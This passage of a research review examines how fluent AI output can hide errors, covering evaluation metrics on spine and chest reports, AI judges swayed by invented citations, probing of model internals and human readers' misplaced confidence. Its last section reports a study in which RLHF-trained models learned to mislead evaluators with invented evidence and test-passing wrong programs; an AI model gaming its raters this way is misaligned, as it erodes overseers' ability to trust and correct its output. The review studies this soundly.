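- CheXbert labels each of 14 chest conditions as positive, negative, uncertain or blank, and compares the labels. *ReEvalMed* (2025) points out that it misses changes in severity. A similar program for the spine, with one label for disc herniation and one for a narrow canal, would also miss the wrong level.
- RadGraph extracts entities, such as "herniation" and "L4-L5", and the relations between them, such as one being located at the other. It computes an F1 score for each, which combines precision and recall, and averages the two.
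- GREEN uses a language model to count matched findings and clinically significant errors. The score is matches / (matches + errors).

The table gives the scores for the two edited sentences. The RadGraph scores hold if the program extracts five entities and three relations from each sentence and accepts only identical words as matches. The GREEN scores hold if the language model reads both sentences correctly and counts the wrong level as one error and the narrow canal as one match.

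| Measure | Wrong level | Reworded |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.73 | 0.00 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.92 | 0.26 |
| Condition labels | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| GREEN | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Only GREEN puts the two sentences in the right order, and only if its language model makes no mistakes.

### Planted errors in spine reports

In *Beyond Fluency*, Palau, Vogt and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind on reports of lower-back MRI scans. They edited reference reports with fixed rules and scored each edited report against its original. They rescaled the scores so that an identical report gets 100 and a string of random words of the same length gets 0.

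| Edit | Effect on meaning | Fall in BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | None intended | 6.6% |
| Stock phrases added, or whole report repeated | None intended | 11.5% |
| Negation reversed | Finding appears or disappears | 6.6% |
| Spinal level changed | Finding in the wrong place | 5.3% |
| Medical terms exchanged | Mixed | 5.5% |

Giving the wrong spinal level lowered the score less than half as much as making superficial changes, such as adding "Certainly, here is the report based on the MRI image". Reversing a negation lowered the score by the same amount as using synonyms.

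The study's categories do not fully separate changes in wording from changes in meaning. The main text treats exchanged terms as errors, while the supplement says they preserve the meaning. Only some do. "Stenosis" means narrowing, but a disc bulge is not a herniation. One of the stock phrases, "No additional significant abnormalities are identified", is also a claim about the patient.

The penalties also depend on how many words each rule changed. Repeating a report doubles its length, while changing a level may alter only a few words. The study therefore shows that a serious error can lower the score very little when it is short, but not that BERTScore penalizes a wrong level less than a synonym per word changed.

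Before rescaling, BERTScore also gives similar scores to useful and useless reports. MAIRA-2, a model designed for chest X-rays, began its report on one spine scan by describing clear lungs and a normal heart. Its reports on the collection that included this scan averaged 89.7 out of 100, compared with 91.6 for the best model.

*QureRadEmbed* (2026) measures how often a metric scores a report with an error lower than a harmless rewrite of the original. Guessing would succeed 50% of the time. When the error was a swap of left and right, a score based on embeddings of whole reports succeeded only 10% of the time on one set of reports and 7% on another, while GREEN succeeded about 80% of the time.

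GREEN did much worse when the harmless rewrite was a shortened version of the report, succeeding between 36% and 54% of the time on three sets. This is probably because the short versions left out normal findings, which GREEN counted as missing. Penalizing these omissions is sometimes fair, because a doctor may need to know that something is absent.

A single error may also barely change a good metric's score. *CTest-Metric* (2026) inserted increasing numbers of errors into CT reports. GREEN fell by 0.08 at the lowest error level, 0.13 at the next and 0.61 at the highest. BERTScore fell by only 0.02 at the highest level.

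### Fluent reports that name the wrong disc

Palau and colleagues also tested the models' diagnoses directly. For each type of finding, such as a narrowed disc, they asked the models to list the levels where it was present or answer "None". The two models with the highest language scores, MedGemma-27B and ChatGPT-5.0, had a balanced accuracy of 50% to 56%, where chance is 50%.

MedGemma-27B reported disease at L4-L5 in 73.9% of the cases that had it and 65.6% of the cases that didn't. For L5-S1, the lowest disc, the figures were 83.7% and 70.8%. At the four higher levels, it found at most 2.1% of the diseased discs and never reported disease in a healthy disc. Disease is most common in the two lowest discs, so a model that relied on its language prior would give roughly these answers.

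The test was hard in some ways because each model received a single slice from the middle of the scan, with instructions to answer "None" if it was uncertain. Those instructions could explain some of the missed disease, but not the frequent false alarms in the lower discs.

As further evidence that the models ignore the image, Palau and colleagues report that BERTScore changed by at most 0.2 points when they varied the type of MRI image, the slice or the prompt. This evidence is weaker because different images of the same patient should mostly lead to the same findings, and BERTScore would barely change if a finding were wrong.

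### A judge that ranks models but misses their errors

An AI judge can recognize a paraphrase, so in principle it can avoid the problems of word matching, but it may still miss a false statement. Kim and colleagues, whose study of chess comments used human ratings, also built an AI judge called GCC-Eval. It receives a human comment on the move and a chess engine's analysis, then scores a machine's comment from 1 to 5 on qualities including relevance and completeness. It gave 4.9 to the comment about the queen on e4, although two of that comment's three claims were false.

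To see whether this was typical, Hebbar and colleagues scored 1,948 comments with GCC-Eval and their own claim-by-claim audit, ACT-Eval. In 451 of them, at least half of the checkable sub-claims were wrong. GCC-Eval still gave 33.5% of these a relevance score of 4 or more.

That figure combines comments from models of very different strength, and separate results give a different picture of how well the judge detected bad comments. The table shows, for each model, how often comments written without chess tools received a relevance score of at least 4.

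| Model | Mostly wrong comments | All comments |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 96.9% | 96.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 92.3% | 93.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.0% | 7.4% |

The judge scored the stronger models much higher, but among comments from the same model, the mostly wrong ones scored about as well as the rest. Hebbar and colleagues conclude that the judge separates models largely by fluency.

A high relevance score for a false comment isn't necessarily an error, since a false claim about a bishop can be highly relevant to a move that concerns the bishop. The relevance score is therefore not a reliable sign that a comment is correct.

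An invented example shows why such a judge can look good. Model A writes 100 texts, 90 of them true, and model B writes 100, 40 of them true. The judge accepts everything in A's polished style and rejects everything in B's clumsy style. It ranks the models correctly, and its verdicts are right for 150 of the 200 texts, or 75%. But it accepts all ten of A's false texts and rejects all 40 of B's true ones. Because it gives all of A's texts the same verdict, it can't help a reader tell which of them are true.

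A judge has to separate true texts from false ones by the same model, and a high correlation between its average scores and human rankings of models doesn't show that it can. *JuICE* (2026), a test of how well AI judges identify cultural errors, cites a similar argument that correlations between outcomes can't by themselves show that a judge measures reliably.

### A legal exam with two sets of marks

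Poland's National Appeal Chamber decides disputes over public contracts. Candidates for membership take an exam that includes writing a judgment in a set case. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, had three models write this judgment and submitted the texts to the official examining committee. They also had GPT-4o mark the same texts, using the committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis.

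In each cell, the committee's mark comes first and GPT-4o's second.

| Model | Legal provisions (max. 30) | Style and language (max. 10) | Total (max. 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0 / 28 | 7 / 8 | 37 / 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0 / 28 | 7 / 8 | 30 / 90 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 0 / 28 | 3 / 8 | 8 / 85 |

The pass mark was 50. The committee scored all three models below it, while GPT-4o scored them well above it. The criterion for legal provisions required the text to use existing, necessary and applicable laws. The committee found that some of the cited provisions didn't exist and that some real ones didn't apply.

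The committee praised the polish of the two stronger models' writing but found their legal terminology imprecise. At first glance, GPT-4.1's text looked to its members like a professional judgment. GPT-4o wasn't a reliable judge even of style. Its style marks were close to the committee's for these two models but far too high for Bielik, a small Polish model whose text the committee described as too terse to follow.

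GPT-4o also gave the three texts totals within five points of each other, while the committee's totals differed by 29 points. The exam covered only three texts and one judge, now an old model, so we can't use it to estimate how often AI judges fail in law. But it shows that an AI judge may not apply the criteria and correct answer it is given.

### Agreement with experts in healthcare

Results in healthcare look better on average. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, reviewed 134 studies published between January 2023 and February 2026. They compared the AI judges with experts on three common statistics:

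| Statistic | Studies compared | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of verdicts that agree | 13 | 0.83 | 0.66–0.96 |
| Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance) | 10 | 0.78 | 0.59–0.88 |
| Correlation of scores | 13 | 0.69 | 0.40–0.94 |

These medians come from a small part of the literature, and the studies differ in task, judge and scoring rules. Agreement tended to be higher when the task was narrow and the criteria were explicit. It was lower for matters such as the quality of counseling.

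The reference standard can also change the result. In one study, a judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time. In another, raw agreement was 0.80 but kappa was 0.59, because most of the texts belonged to the same category and the judge could often agree by chance.

One result in the review comes close to a planted-error test. When Claude Opus 4.6 checked medical concepts, it agreed well with human annotators on the original concepts (kappa 0.78) but much less on altered versions (kappa 0.24). A judge that does well on ordinary material may therefore do badly on the altered cases that are most important to catch.

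Li and colleagues also found reports of AI judges rewarding fluent text despite factual errors, and treating clear organization as a sign of completeness and an assertive tone as a sign of professional credibility. In one study of clinical summaries, AI judges' scores sometimes correlated less well with experts' ratings than BERTScore did.

### False citations and missing evidence

In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested which features of style mislead judges most. Each judge chose between a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question. To test authority bias, the researchers added invented citations, institutions and scholarly jargon to the wrong answer and left the right one plain. In the other two tests, they paired a confident wrong answer with a hesitant right one, and a professionally formatted wrong answer with a plain right one.

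The table shows how often each judge chose the right answer, with 500 pairs per test.

| Judge | False citations | Confident tone | Formatting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 99.0% | 97.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2% | 92.4% | 95.2% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% | 92.8% | 91.2% |

False citations reduced the judges' accuracy by far the most, and Gemma did little better than chance. The questions for the first two tests came from the same source, and the judges did well when the wrong answer merely sounded confident. They could therefore probably identify many of the right answers, but chose the wrong ones when those came with references. This matters in fields such as law and medicine, where citations are part of the usual style.

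Warning the judges about the bias beforehand raised their scores to 90.6%, 82.8% and 74.8%. Asking a judge to review its own decision afterwards helped less. Yin and colleagues found that the judge typically recognized that the citation was fake and the claim false, but still described its decision as unbiased.

Judges can also overlook a change in how certain a statement is. *FACTWASH* (2026) studies AI systems that rewrite what they are told as notes for later use and sometimes turn hearsay into fact. Asked whether each note would mislead a later reader, an AI judge missed 14 of the 20 misleading notes in one set. Its stated reason was that the notes preserved the core fact. A larger model did better but still missed some, and a different prompt might help, according to the study.

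Judges sometimes fail because they don't have the right evidence. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a judge that saw only the text had a balanced accuracy of 56.5%, and one that also saw a reference answer did no better, at 55.2%. Giving the judge the source material from which the text was generated raised the share of errors it caught by about 32 percentage points. A judge of a radiology report or a chess comment likewise needs the case record, in a form it can read.

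### Scoring fluency without the facts

Showing that a text is fluent but false requires scoring its fluency separately from its accuracy. Several methods can produce a fluency score, but with each of them the text's accuracy can still affect the score.

The simplest way to score fluency separately from accuracy is to tell an AI judge to rate grammar, terminology and structure and to ignore whether the text is true. Many of the scoring guides in Li and colleagues' review already separate presentation from factual accuracy. A planted error can test whether the instruction works. If the experimenter changes only "L4-L5" to "L2-L3", the fluency score should stay the same.

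Another method is to compute perplexity, which measures how predictable a text is to a language model. The formula is

perplexity = exp(total loss / number of tokens)

A text with an average loss of 0.2 nats per token has a perplexity of about 1.2, and one with an average loss of 2.0 has a perplexity of about 7.4. A model used to measure how well a text fits a field should be trained on that field's texts. It should not be given the scan or other case record, because that would make true statements more predictable than false ones.

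Even when computed without the case record, perplexity depends partly on which facts a report states. If disease is more common at L4-L5 than at L2-L3, a false report of the common level may score better than a true report of the rare one. Replacing levels, names and numbers with placeholders before scoring would reduce this effect. Stock phrases also lower perplexity, so a sensible target is the range of scores that human reports get rather than the lowest possible score.

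A text can also be compared directly with a collection of human writing. Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, start at each word of a text and find the longest run of words from there that appears anywhere in the collection. The average length of these runs is the overlap density:

ρ = (1/*N*) Σ ℓ<sub>*i*</sub>

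Here *N* is the number of words and ℓ<sub>*i*</sub> is the length of the run that starts at word *i*. If the collection contains the whole phrase "heart size is normal", the runs have lengths 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the density is 2.5. The phrase gets this score whether or not the patient's heart is normal.

Anand and colleagues compared human texts with continuations written by models before and after the training that turns them into assistants. In all five kinds of writing they tested, including news and scientific abstracts, human texts had the highest density and the assistants' texts the lowest. The study used a general collection of texts, but the same calculation would work with radiology reports or court judgments. Stock phrases score well on this measure, as they do on perplexity.

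### Why one combined score is not enough

A combined score can hide large differences in fluency and correctness. In Kim and colleagues' chess ratings, the average of the two is 0.60 for GPT-4o's comments and 0.62 for the human ones, even though GPT-4o's comments were much more fluent and the human ones were much more accurate.

Some metrics combine such scores. *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes RadCliQ, which merges BLEU, BERTScore, RadGraph F1 and a comparison of CheXbert's results into one number that should agree better with radiologists. This may help to rank systems, but a reader can't tell from the number whether a model improved its findings or its phrasing. Separate scores for fluency and factual precision show which one improved.

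### Checks before trusting a measure

Before relying on a measure's numbers, researchers should check the following:

- The measure lowers the score more for planted errors than for harmless rewrites, including errors of only one word. The results should be broken down by type of error, since a metric may notice an invented finding but miss a wrong side.
- It separates true texts from false ones within the output of a single model.
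- It catches errors for the right reason. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tests judges on texts that cite legal clauses no longer in force. A judge gets credit only if it names the clause and gives that reason, and false alarms on matching correct texts count against it. A judge that flags everything scores no better than zero.
- It gives a poor score to an input-free baseline, such as the same normal report for every patient.
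- It agrees with experts about as well as they agree with each other, after allowing for chance, on the kind of text it will score. Experts have biases too, so they should check statements against the case record instead of rating a general impression.
- It passes these tests again whenever the judge model or its prompt changes.

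## Evidence from inside the model

When a model's radiology report puts a fracture on the wrong side, readers can't tell why from the text. The model may have failed to pick up the side from the scan, or it may have encoded the correct side internally and still written the wrong one. *Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) calls the first kind of error a representation failure and the second a utilization failure. A better image encoder could fix a representation failure but might do nothing for a utilization failure. To tell them apart, researchers need the model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its output.

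### Probing, attribution and intervention

A language model processes its input in a series of steps called layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. Models that accept images also have a vision encoder, which turns the image into visual tokens that the language model processes alongside the words.

Probing tests whether hidden states contain a particular fact. Researchers collect the hidden states for many inputs, label each input with the fact (for example, whether the scan shows a fracture), and train a small classifier to predict the label. A linear probe, the simplest kind, computes a weighted sum of the hidden state's numbers for each label and picks the label with the highest sum. *CueClash* (2026) explains that if a probe does well on new inputs, the information is available in the hidden states, whether or not the model uses it. *Where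 Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) warns that when a probe fails, the information may still be present in a form that the probe can't read.

Attribution methods trace what influenced each word of a model's output. *What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?* (2026) estimates how much each output word depends on the input image by replacing the image's features with zeros. Other methods use attention weights, which set how much each earlier token contributes to the current calculation. These weights show which tokens the model used, but not what information it took from them.

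In an intervention experiment, researchers change a model's activations but not its input. Suppose they edit the activations until a probe's output changes from "right" to "left". If the model then also writes "left" in its report, the report depends on what they edited. This is the most direct evidence that the model uses the information the probe detects. However, any large edit can disturb a model, so careful studies also try random edits of the same size.

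### Board positions inside game-playing models

Board games suit these methods because a program can compute the true position after any list of moves. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap some of the opponent's discs, which then change color.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small model, Othello-GPT, on lists of Othello moves without showing it a board or the rules. After training on 20 million random games, its preferred next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorization can't explain this, because a version trained without the games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves still chose illegal moves only 0.02% of the time.

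The researchers then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of the squares wrong, not much better than the roughly 27% for an untrained network. A slightly more complex probe got only 1.7% wrong at the best layer, while the same kind of probe still got about 26% wrong on the untrained network. The more complex probe was therefore reading something Othello-GPT had learned, not just computing the board itself.

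To test whether the model used this internal board, the researchers edited the hidden states until the probe's output changed for one square, then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the edited board. Across 1,000 positions, the predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors. Without the edit, they would have averaged 2.68 errors against the same legal moves.

A follow-up, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), found that linear probes do work if the labels are "mine", "yours" and "empty". The earlier probes had looked for black and white discs, but the players alternate, so a black disc is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) recovered the board layout from seven language models with up to 99% accuracy. These results count against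 the strongest reading of Bender and Koller's argument, since the models learned about a board from move lists alone.

The evidence from chess is more mixed. *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025) describes work in which editing a model's internal record of the pieces shifted its moves in predictable ways. But Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 small chess models and found that in most of them, the board position that could be read from the model's internals had little connection to its moves.

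Their test used an opponent that chose legal moves likely to provoke an illegal reply. In ordinary games, the models with the most training data made legal moves at least 99.75% of the time. Against this opponent, a model trained on 16 million human games made an illegal move in nearly 40% of games, and in 86% when the games started with 60 random moves.

Balogh and Jelasity also tried an opponent that chose moves to confuse the board probe. When models with large training sets made illegal moves against it, only 2% to 19% of those moves were legal on the board that the probe read. (The paper describes this ratio in two opposite ways, but only this reading fits its conclusion.) So the models usually made these illegal moves even though the board that the probe read was accurate enough to rule them out.

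This doesn't directly contradict the Othello result, because the chess probes read only the last layer, and a model could use its representation of the board in earlier layers. Li and colleagues got their best results by editing from the middle of the network onward.

A model that puts a bishop on the wrong square in a chess comment, as weaker models often did in Hebbar and colleagues' audit, may therefore still have tracked the bishop correctly. A researcher could check by probing the model just before it names the square. If the probe finds the bishop in the right place, the error arose in putting the position into words, and more training in tracking pieces may not help. The game-playing models wrote only moves, so we can't learn from them which problem is more common in commentary.

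### Visual facts that don't reach the answer

Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in plain sight*, compared what a vision encoder's features reveal with what the full model answers. In the matching tasks, one image has a marked point and another has four candidates. The encoder readout simply picks the candidate whose features are most similar to those of the marked point. These are the results with an encoder called DINOv2:

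| Task | Encoder readout | Model's answer | Model's answer with a blank image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match a point in two views of one scene | 81.9% | 17.0% | 25.1% |
| Match a part on two different objects | 53.6% | 22.5% | 29.8% |
| Choose the closer of two objects | 88.7% | 65.3% | 59.7% |
| Find the odd object out | 59.8% | 31.5% | 31.1% |

On the matching tasks, the model did no better than guessing, which would score 25%. The visual features mostly kept the relevant information as they passed through the language model. On most tasks, retraining the language model helped more than retraining the encoder or the component that connects the two.

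The comparison favors the encoder readout, though, because the readout receives the exact locations of the marked points and the model has to find them. Zhang (2026), in *Seen but Unsaid*, raises this point about a similar readout and instead probes the hidden state from which the model produces its answer. The results show two different failures:

- **Matching identical copies of a squiggle.** Qwen3-VL-8B answered 41% of the questions correctly, while the probe reached 64%. Removing or amplifying the signal that the probe read changed the model's accuracy by at most 0.2 points. The answer was readable in the right place, but the output didn't use it.
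- **Matching parts of different objects, such as the same leg on two animals.** The model and the probe both scored about 44%. A readout of the relevant image regions scored 16 points higher than the probe, so the information was in the visual tokens but never reached the place where the model answers.

Veikherman and colleagues estimate how common utilization failures are in questions about the color, material or shape of objects in photographs. Their probe checks whether the visual tokens for, say, a traffic light favor "red" over other colors. It detected evidence for the right answer in 84.4% of LLaVA-1.6-7B's errors and 70.0% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's.

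A probe can detect evidence that isn't there, so they also calculate a lower bound:

lower bound = 1 − *m* / *m*<sub>noise</sub>

Here *m* is the share of errors in which the probe detects no evidence, and *m*<sub>noise</sub> is the same share with noise added over the object. If the probe tended to detect evidence whatever the image showed, the noise would make little difference and the bound would be close to zero. The bounds were 77.5% and 61.0%. Both bounds depend on the assumption that the probe detects nothing at least as often when the evidence is absent as when noise partly hides it.

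As a further check, the researchers increased the model's attention to the part of the image containing the object in question. This corrected 25.2% of the errors in which the probe had found evidence and 12% of the others. The difference supports their diagnosis, but about three quarters of the apparent utilization failures remained.

Similar failures occur in medicine. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) examines pneumothorax, or air between the lung and the chest wall. Two models answered "no" for nearly every scan that showed the condition, but probes of their hidden states detected it with an AUC of 0.72 to 0.75. AUC is the chance that a probe ranks a random scan with the condition above a random scan without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The hidden states therefore contained some information about the condition, but the signal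 was weaker than in the models that did detect it.

Even that kind of result needs checking, because a probe can learn a shortcut. In one collection, many patients with pneumothorax already had a chest drain, the tube that treats it. Counting only the cases without a drain lowered the AUC for one model, Lingshu, from 0.786 to 0.598, because its probe had partly been detecting the tube.

Sometimes the language prior outweighs a fact the model has encoded. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) tested ten models on images that conflict with expectations, such as a blue banana. When a model answered "yellow", its hidden states encoded "blue" about as strongly as when it answered correctly. Whether "blue" scored higher than "yellow" at the final layer predicted whether the model answered correctly.

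The same may be true of some descriptions of missing images, like those Asadi and colleagues collected. In *To See or To Please* (2026), the model invented an answer for 28.1% of the image-question pairs even though its hidden states clearly distinguished a blank image from the real one.

Other errors seem to begin with the encoding. *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (2026) found that some cues, including color and the difference between foreground and background, were only weakly readable at every layer in its tests.

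### A readable answer that doesn't depend on the image

In *Decodable Is Not Grounded*, Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026) show how a successful probe followed by a successful intervention can mislead researchers into thinking that a model has unused visual knowledge. They asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B where one object was relative to another, then repeated the questions with a gray image. Guessing between the two directions would score 50%.

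| Direction | Probe accuracy | Answers with the image | Answers with a gray image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right | 84.9% | 82.4% | 49.4% |
| Above or below | 94.1% | 58.5% | 59.6% |
| In front or behind | 77.2% | 31.4% | 45.1% |

The second row looks like a utilization failure, but the gain from amplifying the "above or below" signal is weak evidence for one. Amplification raised accuracy by 21 points, and by 19 points even with the gray image, so the gain had almost nothing to do with what the image showed. The model mostly answered "above" by default.

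Liao and colleagues attribute the probe's 94.1% to the same default preference for "above". That can't be the whole explanation, because a constant preference wouldn't identify the right answer so often. The question's wording may also reveal the answer, since a lamp is usually above a table. Training and testing the probe on gray images would show how much the wording contributes.

The last row shows another kind of failure. The model did worse with the image than without it, so it was using the image but drawing the wrong conclusion.

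### Competition between the prompt and memory

Models can also fail to use facts in a text prompt. *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (2026) found that models counting items in a text encoded the count accurately, but in a form almost unrelated to the one the output layer uses to choose a digit.

Some detectors try to catch ungrounded text by measuring how much the model draws on its prompt as it writes. *Lookback Lens* (2024) compares attention to the prompt with attention to the model's own earlier words. As *LEMON* (2026) explains, the method averages the attention per token in each part. The lookback ratio is then

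*A*<sub>prompt</sub> / (*A*<sub>prompt</sub> + *A*<sub>response</sub>)

If prompt tokens receive an average attention weight of 0.004 and earlier response tokens receive 0.012, the ratio of the prompt average to the sum of both is 0.25. Each of the model's many attention heads has its own set of weights, and therefore its own ratio. A linear classifier combines these ratios to predict whether a passage is unsupported. The classifier did slightly better than one that used hidden states, and clearly better than models trained to judge whether one text supports another.

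*ReDeEP* (2024) separately scores how much the model uses the retrieved documents and how much it relies on knowledge stored in its weights. Combining the two scores detected hallucinations better than using either kind of signal alone.

A model can attend to the right evidence and still give a wrong answer. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) found that the deeper layers of image models often focused on the relevant region even when the answer was wrong. An attention-based detector could miss these errors.

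Without a document to consult, a model has to recall the answer or decline. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) uses circuit tracing to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. Circuit tracing follows how features, internal patterns that respond to recognizable concepts, affect each other and the output.

The researchers found that the model declines to answer by default. When a name is familiar, such as Michael Jordan's, "known entity" features suppress this default and the model answers. This can cause errors when the model recognizes a name, such as that of the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, but lacks the fact requested, because the name alone may be familiar enough to switch off the default. The researchers tested their explanations by suppressing and strengthening features, though their method gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts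 they tried.

This could help explain invented citations. The name of a well-known judge or court might be enough to make the model start answering, even if it has no record of the decision.

### Limits of the internal evidence

Researchers may be able to find a fact inside a model without being able to make the model use it. Liao and colleagues cite a study in which probes were almost perfect but interventions corrected only about 20% of errors.

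Most of the models in this research are small, and most of the tasks ask for a single word or a choice between options. *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (2026), for example, found the true number of objects in models' hidden states when their answers were wrong. It used models of up to 8 billion parameters and artificial images with at most nine objects, and tested its intervention on only one model. A full radiology report contains many such facts, and the model also has to choose which ones to mention.

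Choosing a probe's layer after seeing the test results can also inflate its score. In the pneumothorax study, Qwen's best layer chosen this way gave an AUC of 0.634, compared with 0.578 when the layer was chosen without the test data.

Detectors need testing in each field where people plan to use them. *Lookback Lens* transferred reasonably well between question answering and summarization, but professional reports may be harder. Stock phrases are predictable, so a model may write them with little attention to the prompt even when they are true of the patient. A detector trained on news summaries could flag these phrases as unsupported, yet miss an error where the model named the wrong vertebra while attending closely to the prompt.

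## Studies of human readers

Hospitals and other users of AI drafts usually rely on a person to catch errors. How well this works depends on what the reader can check. Suppose a report places a herniated disc at L2-L3 when the scan shows it at L4-L5. A patient has no reason to doubt the report. Neither does a radiologist who hasn't seen the scan, because discs herniate at both levels. A radiologist who has the scan can find the error, but only by checking the report against it.

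### Long explanations and stated confidence

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people questions with a model's answers and explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The participants had nothing to check the answers against, and most lacked expertise in the subjects. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, all now old.

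Readers given ordinary explanations could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Their average AUC was between 0.59 and 0.60, where guessing gives 0.5. The models' probabilities had a higher AUC, 0.75 to 0.78, so the explanations failed to convey uncertainty that the researchers could measure inside the models.

A second experiment varied the length of the explanations. The long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, while the shortest gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am sure". Readers were more confident after long explanations but no better at spotting wrong answers. The AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the shortest, a difference the study treats as no real change.

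The phrase "I am not sure" lowered readers' confidence. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings where this wording happened to match the model's own probability, readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

A model's stated confidence can also mislead readers. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), people answered questions before and after seeing a model's answer and its confidence. Their accuracy rose from 62.4% to 69.9%, but their own confidence rose about twice as much, from 68.5% to 84.5%.

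### Assertive tone

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) studied tone. Crowd workers looked for errors in news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Models had written these texts under instructions about style that the workers could not see. The researchers checked a sample of 300 themselves for comparison.

The crowd workers reported too few factual errors overall, especially when the text was assertive. They reported more factual errors in cautious texts than in ordinary ones, although the researchers had found fewer. Cautious texts tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers admit that their own checks weren't strictly unbiased.

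For some of the texts, the models were told to write like an expert, using long words and technical terms. This made no significant difference to how many factual errors the crowd workers reported. An assured tone may therefore hide errors from lay readers more effectively than a field's vocabulary does.

The same study included a swap test to check that readers were paying attention. Some pairs included a text that a model had written for a different request, and readers rated it below the other text more than 97% of the time. People easily notice a text on the wrong subject, so the errors they miss are mostly in the details.

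There is less evidence about experts who lack the case record. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a study in which 49 health professionals rated 20 replies to patients, half written by GPT-3.5 and half by doctors. They rated GPT-3.5's replies higher for empathy and readability, but not significantly higher for accuracy. These professionals apparently didn't treat pleasant writing as a sign of accuracy, although 20 replies are too few to rule out a modest effect. Expertise helps readers recognize bad general advice, but without the record they can't check whether a patient takes the drug that a reply mentions.

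### How training on approval can widen the gap

Developers often tune models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare a model's answers, a second model called a reward model learns to predict their judgments, and the developers then train the first model to score well with the reward model. The approval rate that results from human judgments is

approval = *a* · *t* + (1 − *a*) · *f*

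Here *a* is the share of answers that are right, *t* is the share of right answers that people accept, and *f* is the share of wrong answers they accept. Training is meant to raise approval by raising *a*, but it can also do so by raising *f*. If half the answers are right and *f* rises by 20 percentage points, approval rises by 10 points without any answer becoming more accurate.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this effect in two small models with 7 billion parameters. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators had the passage, but only three minutes to decide. The passage was about 5,000 tokens long, so they would have had to read more than 1,200 words a minute to finish it. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to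 judge a program and could run their own tests.

For the reading task, the study used two reward models, one trained on judgments of similar arguments and one on general preferences between chatbot answers. For the programming task, it rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had relied on simple tests. The table shows how well the human evaluators did before and after the language model's training.

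| Task and reward | Wrong answers accepted | Evaluations that were mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

After training, evaluators' approval of the models' output rose by between 6.0 and 14.3 points, while accuracy barely changed. In the first row, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. Before training, a model might begin by defending one answer and end by defending the other. Afterwards its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence, including statistics, was more convincing. The models' incorrect programs became harder to read but often passed every test the evaluators wrote.

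A later review of the experiment gives good reason not to generalize from these figures. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that the reward models for the reading task never received the passage, so they couldn't have rewarded correct answers. The model being trained received only the beginning of the passage, which in about 87% of examples wasn't enough to determine the answer, so it couldn't learn to answer correctly. One of the original researchers replied that human judges in earlier work hadn't seen the whole story either, but the original paper doesn't mention this restriction.

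Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, giving both models the full passage. They also switched to a newer model and had it reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, the model learned little beyond guessing, so access to the passage accounts for most of the gain. They didn't repeat the other two settings or the human evaluations, so we don't know whether people would have found the remaining wrong answers more convincing than before.

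The original experiment is better read as showing what happens when neither the writer nor the judge can see the case. Training can then reward only persuasiveness, so the text becomes more persuasive. Ordinary training may sometimes resemble this, for example if raters score a long report without opening its source documents. Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness, and those models' wrong answers misled people far less often.

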